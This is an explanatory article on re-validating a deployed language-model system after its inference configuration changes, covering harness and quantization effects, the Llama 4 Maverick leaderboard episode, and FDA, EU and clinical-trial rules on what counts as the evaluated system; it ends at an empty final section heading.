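# Validating a Deployed AI System After Its Inference Setup Changes

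## Why the same model can behave differently once deployed

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes, one fragment at a time, what text is likely to follow. Companies build chat assistants, coding agents and clinical tools on such models. The developer, an outside laboratory or sometimes a regulator normally tests these products before release. Those tests cover one combination of model, software, hardware and settings, but the public often uses a different one, because the operator has compressed the model to save memory, moved it to different chips, rewritten its instructions or connected it to new data. Validating a deployed system after such a change means checking whether the earlier test results still hold.

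The *deployed configuration* is everything that determines what the system in use outputs and does: weights, serving software, hardware, settings, prompts, retrieval, tools and filters. The model is only one part of this system, though people often speak of it as the whole. Following a single request is the easiest way to see the difference.

### The path of a request

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an assistant whether a patient can take ibuprofen while on warfarin. The question is only a small part of the text the model receives. The application first places the *system prompt* in front of it, which contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to answer only questions about medication and to refer doubtful cases to a physician. It also adds the earlier turns of the conversation and a description of each tool the model may call.

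Many systems then perform *retrieval*, in which the application searches a document store, here perhaps the hospital's interaction guidelines, and copies the passages that best match the question into the model's input. If the hospital replaces a guideline or changes how the search ranks documents, the model receives different text with the same question, so its answer can change even though the model is the same.

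Next the software splits the assembled text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the *runtime*, the inference software that loads the model's weights and generates text. The *weights* are the numbers the model learned in training, usually billions of them. The *accelerator* is the chip that does the arithmetic, such as a GPU or TPU. *Precision* is the number of bits used to store each number, and *quantization* is the rounding of weights or intermediate values (activations) to fewer bits. At 4 bits, each weight takes one of sixteen values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the evaluated model, often made by a third party with a single command. Runtimes and accelerators also introduce small rounding differences, since they may do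 the same sums in a different order.

The computation ends in a score for every token that could come next, and the *decoding settings* are the rules for choosing one. The runtime first converts the scores to probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where z is a token's score and T is the temperature. If the two leading tokens score 2.0 and 1.9 and we ignore the rest, their probabilities are about 52.5% and 47.5% at T = 1, and about 73% and 27% at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 100%. Always choosing the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding. Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Length limits cap the answer, and reasoning effort controls how much working text the model generates before it answers.

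The runtime then appends the chosen token to the input and computes the next one, so a tiny numerical difference can grow. If rounding raises the second token's score from 1.9 to 2.01, above the first token's, greedy decoding picks the second token instead, and every later token depends on that choice. If one of the two tokens begins a warning and the other a go-ahead, the pharmacist gets a different answer.

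Filters may screen the input before it reaches the model and the output before it reaches the user. When the model requests a tool call, such as looking up the patient's kidney function, the surrounding software carries it out. The *tool policy* states which external actions the model may take, with what permissions and approvals. The software around the model can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its September 2026 flagship model, includes an internal benchmark of computer-use tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, on which lower scores are better. The previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.0% alone and 4.3% with Auto-review, a safeguard that can deny an agent's actions. Astra scored 2.4% alone and 1.8% with Auto-review. OpenAI normally includes such protections in its agent products, so a test without them does not measure the system those customers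 use.

On a long task the whole path repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, and at each step software selects what stays in the model's input. That software is part of the *harness*, the code around a model that manages its tools, its memory between requests and its input.

### One model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. A system gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same semi-private set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

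The Standard harness offers every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts long conversations, which means that a summary replaces the full record. The two headline figures also come from different reasoning efforts, so the full set of results is more informative:

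| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal reasoning effort, changing the harness moves the score by 36 to 81 percentage points. The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Changing the effort moves the score by 45 points on the Standard harness but by about three on the other, where scores are so close to the ceiling that little difference could show. A developer who tested a change of effort on one harness would therefore learn almost nothing about its effect on the other. The order of the lower rows is less reliable because ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, which may be why "none" beats "low".

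OpenAI had described the mechanism in GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once the company turned on retained reasoning and compaction, using about a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game afresh on every turn from a list of its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its models, but the foundation's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

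Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and it now publishes both results with labels. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex use retained reasoning and compaction, so the higher score better reflects those products. A customer whose code discards the reasoning between calls has a setup closer to the one that produced the lower score.

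Scores can mislead when someone carries them from one configuration to another. OpenAI's launch table compares Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the 7.8% came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the mismatched pair. OpenAI disclosed the harness in a footnote. It also warned that it ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its API, and that production ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its system prompts and tools differ.

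### The Llama 4 Maverick that Meta did not release

In the Astra case the software around the model changed, but in April 2025 Meta reported a rating for a different version of a model than the one it released. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on 5 April, offered the weights of Llama 4 Maverick for download and gave a rating of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a website that shows visitors two anonymous replies to a prompt, asks which is better and turns the votes into a rating. The experimental version held second place there.

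Users soon reported that the public model performed worse elsewhere. On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the recorded comparisons. In an accompanying statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that the submission was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made that clearer. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the customized model's replies as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena corrected for style, the model fell from second place to fifth.

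LMArena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder points out that the differences in score between models were often marginal, so the thirty-place gap overstates the loss of quality. Still, the two versions clearly differed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview excerpted by Willison (2025) that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a Maverick that "could be way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning.

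A broader audit suggests that the episode had a structural cause. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before the Llama 4 release, and found no guarantee that a version on the public leaderboard matched the one available through the provider's API. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the same leaderboard. Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy, updated in April 2026, requires a provider that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. The provider may still choose the system prompt for the test, so a person who runs identical weights without that prompt has a different configuration.

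Even the released weights ran differently from host to host. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison found hosting companies that capped the input of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, at 128,000 or 328,000 tokens, against the 10 million that Meta advertised. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, attributed the uneven quality that users saw to public implementations that still needed several days of adjustment. This explanation was convenient for Meta but plausible, since each host had its own runtime and settings.

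### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which means checking that a system matches its specification, from *validation*, which means checking that it is fit for its intended use, with the users and conditions it will meet. In the hospital, verification would confirm that the server holds the right weights file, the right runtime version, the approved system prompt and the current guidelines. Validation would show that pharmacists who use the assistant get correct and usable answers about drug interactions.

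A system can pass verification and fail validation, for example if the specification never required the assistant to ask about other medicines. A good validation study also can't be relied on if nobody verifies that the system on the ward is the one studied. Arena's written confirmation is a form of verification. The votes that follow measure which reply visitors prefer, which is weak evidence about drug safety even when the model is the right one.

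Both checks require first deciding exactly what is being checked. The US Food and Drug Administration leans towards the assembled product. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a discussion paper under which the agency would evaluate the final user-facing device "as configured" and not the underlying model alone.

### Why neither blanket rule works

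Each part of a configuration changes on its own schedule. Vendors issue runtime updates, some of them security fixes, and document stores may change daily. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI said that a new way of preserving context in Codex, experimental at launch, would become the default for the model in the following weeks, and that it planned to roll out less restrictive cyber safeguards over the same period. A difference in context handling accounted for the gap between the 62.7% and 99.9% scores on ARC-AGI-3.

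One response is to treat every change as a new product. The *sponsor* (the party that seeks authorization for a product or is responsible for a clinical trial) would then need a *full re-review* each time, meaning a new submission, conformity assessment or protocol approval. This is unworkable at the pace of ordinary software maintenance, and it could reduce safety by delaying fixes for known faults while they wait for review. The opposite response is to approve the system once and ignore later changes. The evidence on file then describes a system that no longer exists, and nobody can tell at which update it stopped applying.

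A *regression test* compares the changed system with a fixed baseline to find what has become worse. The tester must first set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss of performance they will accept. With a baseline of 90% correct and a margin of two points, the test has to show that the changed system does not fall below 88%. Individual results can change even when the average does not. If two configurations each fail ten cases in a hundred but have no failures in common, their results differ on twenty. The share of cases that change, in either direction, is the *churn*. A pharmacist whose question moved from right to wrong now gets a wrong answer, even though the average is the same.

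A regression test also requires a written record of the baseline. This *configuration record* is a versioned document that identifies each element of the deployed configuration and its permitted range. ARC Prize keeps a simple version for its benchmark, with a file for each model that lists its name, reasoning levels, token limits and any tools. In the United States, a medical device maker can specify some changes in advance in a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP). If the regulator authorizes the plan together with the device, the maker can then make those changes without a new submission.

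## What regulators and trial rules treat as the evaluated system

A developer can claim that a system is still the one that passed its tests only after deciding what "the system" includes. Regulations and trial standards define it differently because they serve different purposes. The rules for medical devices and for high-risk AI in Europe concern a finished product. Europe's rules for general-purpose AI concern a model, and the trial standards concern a treatment or test that researchers use on patients. An operator who has changed only the runtime or the chip needs to know whether any of these rules or standards cover that change.

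### The FDA discussion paper of August 2026

The clearest definition of the evaluated system comes from a discussion paper with no legal force. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. FDA states on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions, and leaves open whether the agency already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports more than 500 comments.

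Many in the industry had expected draft guidance rather than a discussion paper, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington notes that FDA policy on AI-enabled devices also began with a discussion paper, in 2019, and that the key guidance documents followed years later. In the meantime, policy emerged from individual decisions. PCCPs appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the new paper is meant to inform future guidance, so makers have good reason to study it but can't rely on it.

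Under the paper's approach, the finished device would be evaluated "as configured" for its users, in the wording Eglovitch quotes. The paper expressly excludes evaluating the foundation model (a general-purpose model that other companies adapt to many tasks) or any other part on its own.

This choice follows partly from US law, which defines a medical device by its intended use. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the background paper for a November 2024 advisory meeting, observes that developers do not typically create foundation models for one product or intend them as medical devices. It describes one foundation model that could underlie two products: a tool that identifies tumour tissue on a biopsy image, and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report. The products have different users and could cause harm in different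 ways, so testing their shared model could not establish the safety of either.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that benchmark results for a foundation model are unlikely to establish the competency of a device built on it, because prompting, retrieval, guardrails, workflow and the user interface all shape what the device does. Precedent is scarce. MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites one clearance, in December 2025, for a product called UpDoc. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device submissions, describes UpDoc as a conversational exterior around a deterministic protocol, so a test of the language model alone would leave out the protocol.

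The paper also contains a list of what can change after release. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) give the same six elements:

- the underlying model;
- prompts;
- retrieval strategies;
- guardrails, which are filters and other limits on what the device accepts or produces;
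- orchestration logic, the code that decides which step runs next;
- the user interface.

This list omits precision, runtime, accelerator and decoding settings, although each can alter an answer. The list may be open-ended, since Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) ends its version with "other components". Wilson Sonsini reports that the agency is considering repeat benchmarks after a change to the "deployment architecture", which could cover a new inference engine or a move to other chips. According to Innolitics, the proposed benchmarks include repeated runs of the same case. These would reveal the variation caused by a temperature set too high, but would not identify the setting responsible.

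The paper holds the maker of the finished device responsible for it, no matter who makes the change. Arnold & Porter distinguishes changes made by the sponsor, changes from the model's own evolution, and updates by an outside model developer, which the sponsor may not know about. The agency's partial remedy is a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would give the FDA confidential information about architecture, training data, guardrails and commitments to announce updates. Hall Render stresses that such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that the sponsor would still have to demonstrate the safety and effectiveness of its own device, "including its configuration".

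The paper's scope extends further towards the user than towards the hardware. Wilson Sonsini notes that, for some intended uses, the FDA may evaluate the human and the AI together. The same software can be safe with a specialist who spots its errors but unsafe with a patient who can't, and the paper's two-axis risk grid partly accounts for this. The deployed configuration, as defined in the first section, doesn't include users, so someone who has verified every component of a device has not yet covered everything the FDA may want to evaluate.

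### The January 2025 draft guidance

FDA's earlier *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which gives draft recommendations on what makers should include in a marketing submission, already separated the device from the model. In it, "AI-enabled device" means the whole device, and a narrower term covers only the function that uses AI. "Model" means only the mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from new input data.

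The draft has separate sections for the device and the model. For the device, the agency recommends that makers describe its inputs and outputs, users, the setting and workflow it fits into, and any elements users can configure. For the model, it asks for the architecture, the inputs and outputs, the development process and how data is processed before and after the model runs. Further sections cover the user interface, risk assessment, data management, validation, performance monitoring and cybersecurity. The draft also refers makers to the agency's general guidance on software in premarket submissions, so it does not list everything a submission must contain.

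These definitions fit an image classifier better than a language model. A classifier typically returns a score and the maker sets a threshold, which the draft's categories handle well. With a language model, it is unclear whether the sampling rule belongs to the model or to the processing after it. Quantization is even harder to classify, because rounding the weights changes the numbers used in the computation. A 4-bit copy is therefore strictly a different mathematical construct, but it usually keeps the model's name. The agency seems to have anticipated some of the difficulty, because when it released the draft it asked the public whether the recommendations were adequate for generative AI.

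The document is marked "Not for Implementation", and its recommendations would not bind makers even in final form. The law firms' August and September 2026 commentaries on the discussion paper mention no final version. A sponsor should check the FDA's guidance database before relying on the wording, since the agency can revise a draft substantially before finalizing it.

### European law on systems and on models

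The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Its Annex IV lists the technical documentation that providers must prepare for high-risk systems, such as certain medical devices, recruitment tools and credit scoring systems. The list covers lower layers of the stack than the FDA's published thinking does. Providers must give the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, give the versions of relevant software or firmware and any requirements for updating them, and describe the hardware on which the system is intended to run.

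Annex IV also requires the provider to explain how software components build on or feed into each other, how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, and how the provider used or modified third-party pre-trained systems. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible.

A provider could satisfy much of this list without tying the test results to one configuration. The word "relevant" leaves some room to argue that the version of the inference software does not matter. One entry covers the hardware on which the system is meant to run, and another covers the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate it, but the annex does not require the provider to show that the two match. If a company tested a recruitment tool on its own servers and then sold it for use on customers' smaller machines, with the weights rounded to fit, its file could be accurate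 on every point without including any test of the product customers use. Annex IV also has no entry for system prompts or decoding settings, although a careful provider would probably describe them under design choices.

For general-purpose models, the main text on test conditions is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which providers sign voluntarily to help show that they meet the Act's obligations. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk. Signatories commit to evaluating a model with strong elicitation, meaning a serious effort to bring out what the model can do. This elicitation must match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model equivalent tools and harness, and what a realistic malicious user could get out of it.

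These two requirements can call for testing different configurations. A product with filters and a restrictive system prompt is the right thing to test for ordinary use. A test of misuse may need fine-tuned weights, a better harness and many more attempts, a configuration the company never intends to sell. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores with its two harnesses shows why the Code requires this effort. A signatory that measured a dangerous capability only with a weak harness could badly underestimate it. But a result from the stronger setup estimates what is possible and does not show how often the product on sale behaves badly.

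The Code also calls for a report to the EU's AI Office covering the model versions on offer, how their risks differ, and the system prompt. The Code's documentation form has fields for the hardware and software needed to use the model. The Code therefore comes closer than Annex IV to describing a language model as companies deploy it, but it applies to far fewer companies and does not normally cover a hospital that builds a product on someone else's model.

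### What clinical trials must report

Trial standards address a different problem, which is that readers of a published trial may not be able to tell what the patients received. SPIRIT-AI sets out what a trial protocol should contain when the intervention involves AI, and CONSORT-AI does the same for the report of the finished trial. An international group of researchers published both in 2020 as extensions of the general SPIRIT and CONSORT checklists. They are reporting guidelines, not law, and have influence mainly because journals, funders and ethics committees ask for them.

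Both contain a short item on versions. The protocol should state which version of the AI algorithm the researchers will use, and the report should state which version they used. According to the explanatory text, investigators should also say whether earlier studies evaluated the same version, whether it changed during the trial, and what changed between versions and why. Any operator faces similar questions after an update.

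Under the items that cover the setting, investigators should describe what each site needs to integrate the AI, including, according to the explanations, specialized computing hardware and connections to a particular vendor's cloud. They should also describe how staff select the input data, what expertise users need and how the AI's output feeds into clinical decisions. In this respect, the trial standards resemble the FDA's idea of the human and the AI as one unit.

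The word "version" is a weak point in these standards. They predate the spread of chat assistants, and a version number may well identify everything that matters about a fixed image classifier. For an assistant built on a hosted model, the vendor may change the model under the same catalogue name without investigators hearing about it, and even a full version number for the model would leave out the trial's own prompt and document store. Meta, for example, submitted one version of "Llama 4 Maverick" to a leaderboard and released another under the same name. The items also require only disclosure, so a trial that switched models halfway and said so would comply, even though its pooled result would describe a mixture of two interventions.

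### How far down each text goes

The table compares how the five texts treat each element of the deployed configuration. *Named* means the text mentions the element or its ordinary category, such as "hardware" for the accelerator. *Implied* means a more general requirement covers the element on a fair reading. *Silent* means no specific requirement covers it. General terms such as "the whole device" or "the AI system" do not count, because they would make every cell *Implied*. The row for the discussion paper is based on the accounts by Hall Render, Wilson Sonsini and Innolitics.

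| Text | Weights | Precision | Runtime | Accelerator | Decoding | System prompt | Retrieval | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper (2026) | Named | Silent | Implied | Implied | Silent | Named | Named | Named |
| FDA draft guidance (2025) | Named | Silent | Implied | Implied | Implied | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Implied | Silent | Named | Named | Silent | Silent | Implied | Implied |
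| EU Code of Practice | Named | Implied | Named | Named | Implied | Named | Implied | Named |
| SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI | Named | Silent | Implied | Implied | Silent | Silent | Implied | Silent |

Four of these marks are matters of judgment, and a strict reader would mark all four as silent. The Code covers precision only because a provider must describe the versions on offer, and a compressed copy is one of them. It covers decoding because signatories may have to vary the computing effort a model uses for each answer. The draft guidance covers decoding by analogy with a classifier's threshold, and the trial standards cover retrieval through the item on selecting input data.

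The precision column shows the weakest coverage. A maker can round a model's weights to 4 bits without changing its name, architecture or intended use, and most of these texts don't specifically address that change. Decoding settings are covered only slightly better. Coverage is strongest for parts that have a product name or version number, and weakest for settings an engineer can change in a configuration file.

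### Should the definition rest on components or on performance?

One way to close these gaps is to define the evaluated system by its components, such as its exact weights, runtime version and prompt. The test results would then apply only to that combination, and changing any component would make it a different system. This definition is attractive because two people can check the components and agree on whether they match. It would have exposed the Maverick substitution at once.

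Defining a system by its components treats small and large changes alike. Correcting a typing error in the system prompt produces a different system, just as replacing the weights does. Many sponsors also can't apply this definition, because they reach the model through a vendor's interface and can't see its weights or runtime. And identical components do not guarantee identical performance. The FDA pointed out in its 2024 background paper that a product may be intended to give variable outputs for the same input. If a hospital starts to admit older patients with more complicated prescriptions, its drug-interaction assistant may get worse even though its components haven't changed.

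The alternative is to define the system by its function and performance, so that it remains the same system as long as it does the same job, for the same users, to the same standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues for something close to this as a way to evaluate devices. The business federation, whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, wants the FDA to drop claims of general "competency" and evaluate specific clinical tasks under the intended conditions of use, such as gathering relevant patient information and recognizing when to escalate a case. This approach works even when the components are hidden, and it would let a maker replace a runtime without extra formalities if the device still performed to the same standard.

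A performance definition depends entirely on the tests behind it. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) says that acceptance criteria should derive from design inputs, the written requirements that a device has to meet. She notes that the FDA paper does not discuss how makers should write those requirements for generative AI, a foundational question that she thinks should arguably come before any discussion of risk and assessment. If the hospital has never specified how its assistant should respond when a patient's kidney function is unknown, no test will show that an update changed the response.

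Even with good requirements, a test sample can miss rare failures. According to the FDA paper, as quoted by Eglovitch, the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the traditional method of testing a representative sample. Suppose a compressed model gives a dangerous dosing answer in one out of 200 conversations, and the original never did. A test of 200 independent conversations has a 0.995^200 chance, about 37%, of containing no such answer, and a test of 600 has about a 5% chance. The two models may well count as the same system under the performance definition.

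A performance definition also doesn't indicate when to test. Performance can only be measured at intervals, and something has to prompt each measurement. A component record does this with little effort, since a changed file or version number is visible at once. In practice, a change in the components should count as a change to the system, and performance tests should then determine whether it matters. The FDA paper is compatible with this approach. Hall Render reports that after an update to the model, prompts, retrieval strategy, guardrails or other components, a sponsor could use the device's premarket assessment as the baseline and re-benchmark the device against the same capabilities.

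The division works less well for a sponsor that uses a hosted model, because the vendor holds part of the component record. Hall Render advises such companies to review their contracts for rights to version information, audits and notice of updates. A sponsor without those rights can't tell from the record when to retest, so it has to test on a schedule and accept that the system may have changed since the last run.

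## Writing down the deployed configuration

A component record can prompt a re-test only if it lists the component that changed. Few operators have such a list in one place. The model's name may be in a contract, the runtime version in a build file and the system prompt in a web console, while the temperature may not be recorded anywhere because nobody set it. A configuration record lists all of this under one version number, in enough detail for someone who wasn't involved in the testing to rebuild the tested system.

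### What belongs in the record

An element belongs in the written configuration if changing it could alter the system's outputs or what the system can do with them. This criterion is deliberately broad. The likely size of the effect matters later, when someone has to decide how much to re-test.

The record should include the system's permissions, because changing them can alter the system's effects even when the text it produces stays the same. Suppose an assistant drafts emails and a member of staff sends them. If an administrator lets the assistant send them itself, the drafts don't change, but mistakes the member of staff would have caught now reach the recipients.

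The question applies to things that the operator or a supplier sets. A user's message also alters the output, but it is input, and changes in what people ask belong under monitoring. The user interface is a borderline case, since moving a button doesn't change any answers but cutting off long ones after four lines does. Recording the interface version takes only one line, so it makes sense to include it.

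The record also needs some details about itself. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI inventories. Several suit a configuration record: the author, a version number, the time of the last update, a digital signature and the "generation context", meaning the stage of the software's life at which the author collected the data. The generation context matters because an inventory generated from source code describes what the engineers intended to build, which may differ from what the server runs.

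When an author lacks a version or a hash, the G7 list recommends writing "unknown". This is useful because a blank could also mean that nobody looked. With a hosted model, several entries may have to stay unknown.

### What to write for each layer

The record should identify the weights by a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that an algorithm such as SHA-256 computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Large models come as many files, so the record needs a hash for each, along with the name of the algorithm. An *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained for a particular task and added to the base model, needs its own hash. The record should also state whether the operator merged the adapter into the base weights or loads it separately, because merging before rounding the weights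 gives different numbers from merging afterward.

A hash shows whether two files are identical but not how similar they are, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate. The hash changes when the same weights are saved in another file format, which leaves every answer the same, and also when a week of further training changes thousands of answers.

For precision, the operator should record the number format, the quantization method, the version of the tool and any layers left at higher precision. Many methods also depend on *calibration data*, a sample of text that the tool runs through the model to see which values are typical before choosing how to round. Two engineers using the same method at 4 bits can end up with different weights if one calibrates on English encyclopedia articles and the other on Spanish patient messages. The record should therefore include a hash of the calibration sample,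 and hashes of the original and rounded files so that a reader can trace one to the other. Runtimes can also round other numbers as they work, especially the stored intermediate results that they reuse from token to token, and the setting for that is usually among the runtime's options.

Most operators ship the runtime inside a *container image*, a package holding the software with its libraries, and one hash of the image covers everything inside. The options that the operator passes at start-up are often outside the image and need separate entries. Three kinds are easy to miss:

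- *Kernels* are the low-level routines that perform an operation on the chip. A runtime may have several for the same operation and choose among them automatically, so the record should give the one it chose.
- *Prefix caching* stores the intermediate results for text that many requests share, such as a long system prompt, and reuses them.
- *Speculative decoding* uses a small draft model to propose several tokens at once, which the large model then accepts or rejects. With exact arithmetic and the standard acceptance rule, the answers follow the same probabilities as the large model's own. Some runtimes also offer looser rules that accept near misses for extra speed. The record should name the draft model, the number of tokens it proposes and the rule.

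For the accelerator, the entry covers the chip model, the number of chips, the driver and firmware versions, and how the runtime divides the AI model among the chips. The number of chips matters because dividing a sum among more chips changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. The entry also includes the maximum number of simultaneous requests, because the runtime batches them and the batch size can affect the rounding.

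The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is a file that can be hashed like any other. The *chat template*, which gets less attention, is a short piece of code that joins the system prompt, the earlier turns and the new message into one text, with the markers the model learned in training to recognize as the start of each turn. A missing marker or an extra space changes the tokens the model receives, but the user can't see the change on screen. The template is often in the model's folder, but the runtime may let an operator override it, so the record must state which template is in use.

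If the application doesn't send a decoding setting such as temperature, the runtime may take the value from a file that came with the model or use its own default, and an upgrade can change either. The record should hold the values in effect when the server answers a request: temperature, top-p, repetition penalties, length limits, stop sequences, reasoning effort and any rule that forces the answer into a format.

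The entry for the system prompt is its full text, including any examples and tool descriptions. If the application inserts the date or the name of a ward, the record should contain the template and the permitted values. For example, Innolitics' *FDA Strategy for Foundation Models, Gen AI, LLMs, AI Scribes, and Beyond* (2024) reproduces a request for the FDA's advice on Contrast Llama, a tool that labels CT scans from the text in their file headers. The request includes the whole classification prompt, with its 15 possible labels, an instruction to spell them exactly as shown and a sample answer. A pattern-matching step then turns the model's reply into tags. Editing the sample answer could break that step, so the program that reads the model's output also needs an entry. The diagram of the running system shows Llama 3.2 models both on local machines and in the cloud, and a configuration record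 would need separate runtime and accelerator entries for each.

For retrieval, the record needs the embedding model and a snapshot of the document store, which lists the documents with their versions and hashes on a given date. The *embedding model* turns each passage into a list of numbers so that the software can find passages similar to a question. Replacing it means recomputing the numbers for the entire store, because numbers from two embedding models are not comparable. The record also needs the chunking rule (how long the passages are and how much they overlap), the number of passages the application passes on, and any model that re-orders them first.

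For each tool, the operator should list the version, the description the model reads, the data the tool can reach, whether the tool can write or only read, and which actions need a person's approval. The G7 list includes "tools used by the AI system" but has no element for how independently a system acts. The working group considered adding one but decided against it, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, for example through safety requirements.

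The record should give each filter's version, its threshold and what happens when it blocks something. If a filter is a model, the record should also include its weights and runtime. The same applies to *routing*, where software sends easy requests to a cheaper model, and to a *fallback* model that takes over when the main one is overloaded. A fallback may handle one request in a thousand, and because those requests come at the busiest times, a test under normal load will probably never reach it.

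### Fixed, ranged and monitored elements

Listing an element doesn't mean that it can never change. For each one, the record should state which of three treatments applies.

A *fixed* element has one permitted value, and someone must assess any change to it. Elements should be fixed by default, since this requires the least evidence. Weights, precision and the chat template are natural candidates.

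A *ranged* element may take any value within limits that the operator has tested. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance is useful here, although it is about medical devices with user settings. It recommends that makers describe every element a user can configure, who may configure it and with what training, how users can tell which setting is active, and whether the setting applies to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network. For predefined operating points, such as alert thresholds, it recommends that makers report the performance at each point and explain why they chose those points.

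Testing only the two ends of a range may not be enough. In ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness, "low" reasoning effort scored worse than both "none" and "medium". Some of that may be noise, but an operator who had tested only "none" and "medium" would have missed the drop. Testing each element separately, with the others held at their usual values, also leaves combinations untested. For three elements with three permitted values each, it covers only seven of the 27 combinations.

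A *monitored* element may change freely while the operator watches for trouble. The usual example is a live document store. If a hospital froze its guidelines for six months to preserve its test results, its assistant would give out-of-date advice, which is a greater risk than letting the guidelines change. The operator must still record who may add or remove documents, which sources and formats they may use, what the operator measures, and what result would make the operator stop the system or return to an earlier snapshot. The operator must also log each change so that it can reconstruct the store as it was on a given day.

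The choice depends on how often the element has to change and how much harm a bad change could do before anyone noticed. Convenience is a poor reason to monitor an element. For example, a system prompt that five people can edit through a web console changes often because it is easy to edit, even if it doesn't need to change.

### Recording too little or too much

When the record of a configuration is incomplete, changes go unnoticed and accidents are harder to investigate. If a patient complains about advice from March, investigators need to know which configuration produced it, and by then the operator may have updated the runtime four times. Stamping each logged answer with the record's version number solves this with little effort, provided that the record is complete. An incomplete record can also lead people to blame the wrong change, for example when accuracy falls in the week of a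 new system prompt and nobody wrote down that the driver changed on the same day.

A record that is too long causes different problems. If it has 30 fixed elements and each changes twice a year, staff must assess 60 changes a year, more than one a week. They will start to approve changes without reading them, or postpone security fixes to avoid the paperwork. People also stop updating a document that takes an afternoon to update, and a detailed record that has been wrong for months is more dangerous than a short one that everybody knows is incomplete.

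Most of this trouble comes from treating recording and assessment as one task. Software can collect hundreds of version numbers at each release with almost no effort, but assessing them takes a person's time. An operator can therefore treat the container image as one fixed element, identified by its hash, and attach the automatically generated list of its libraries. When the hash changes, an engineer compares the old and new lists and makes one assessment of the whole update. Access to the list may need to be restricted, since it is also useful to an attacker.

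### What signed models and inventories can establish

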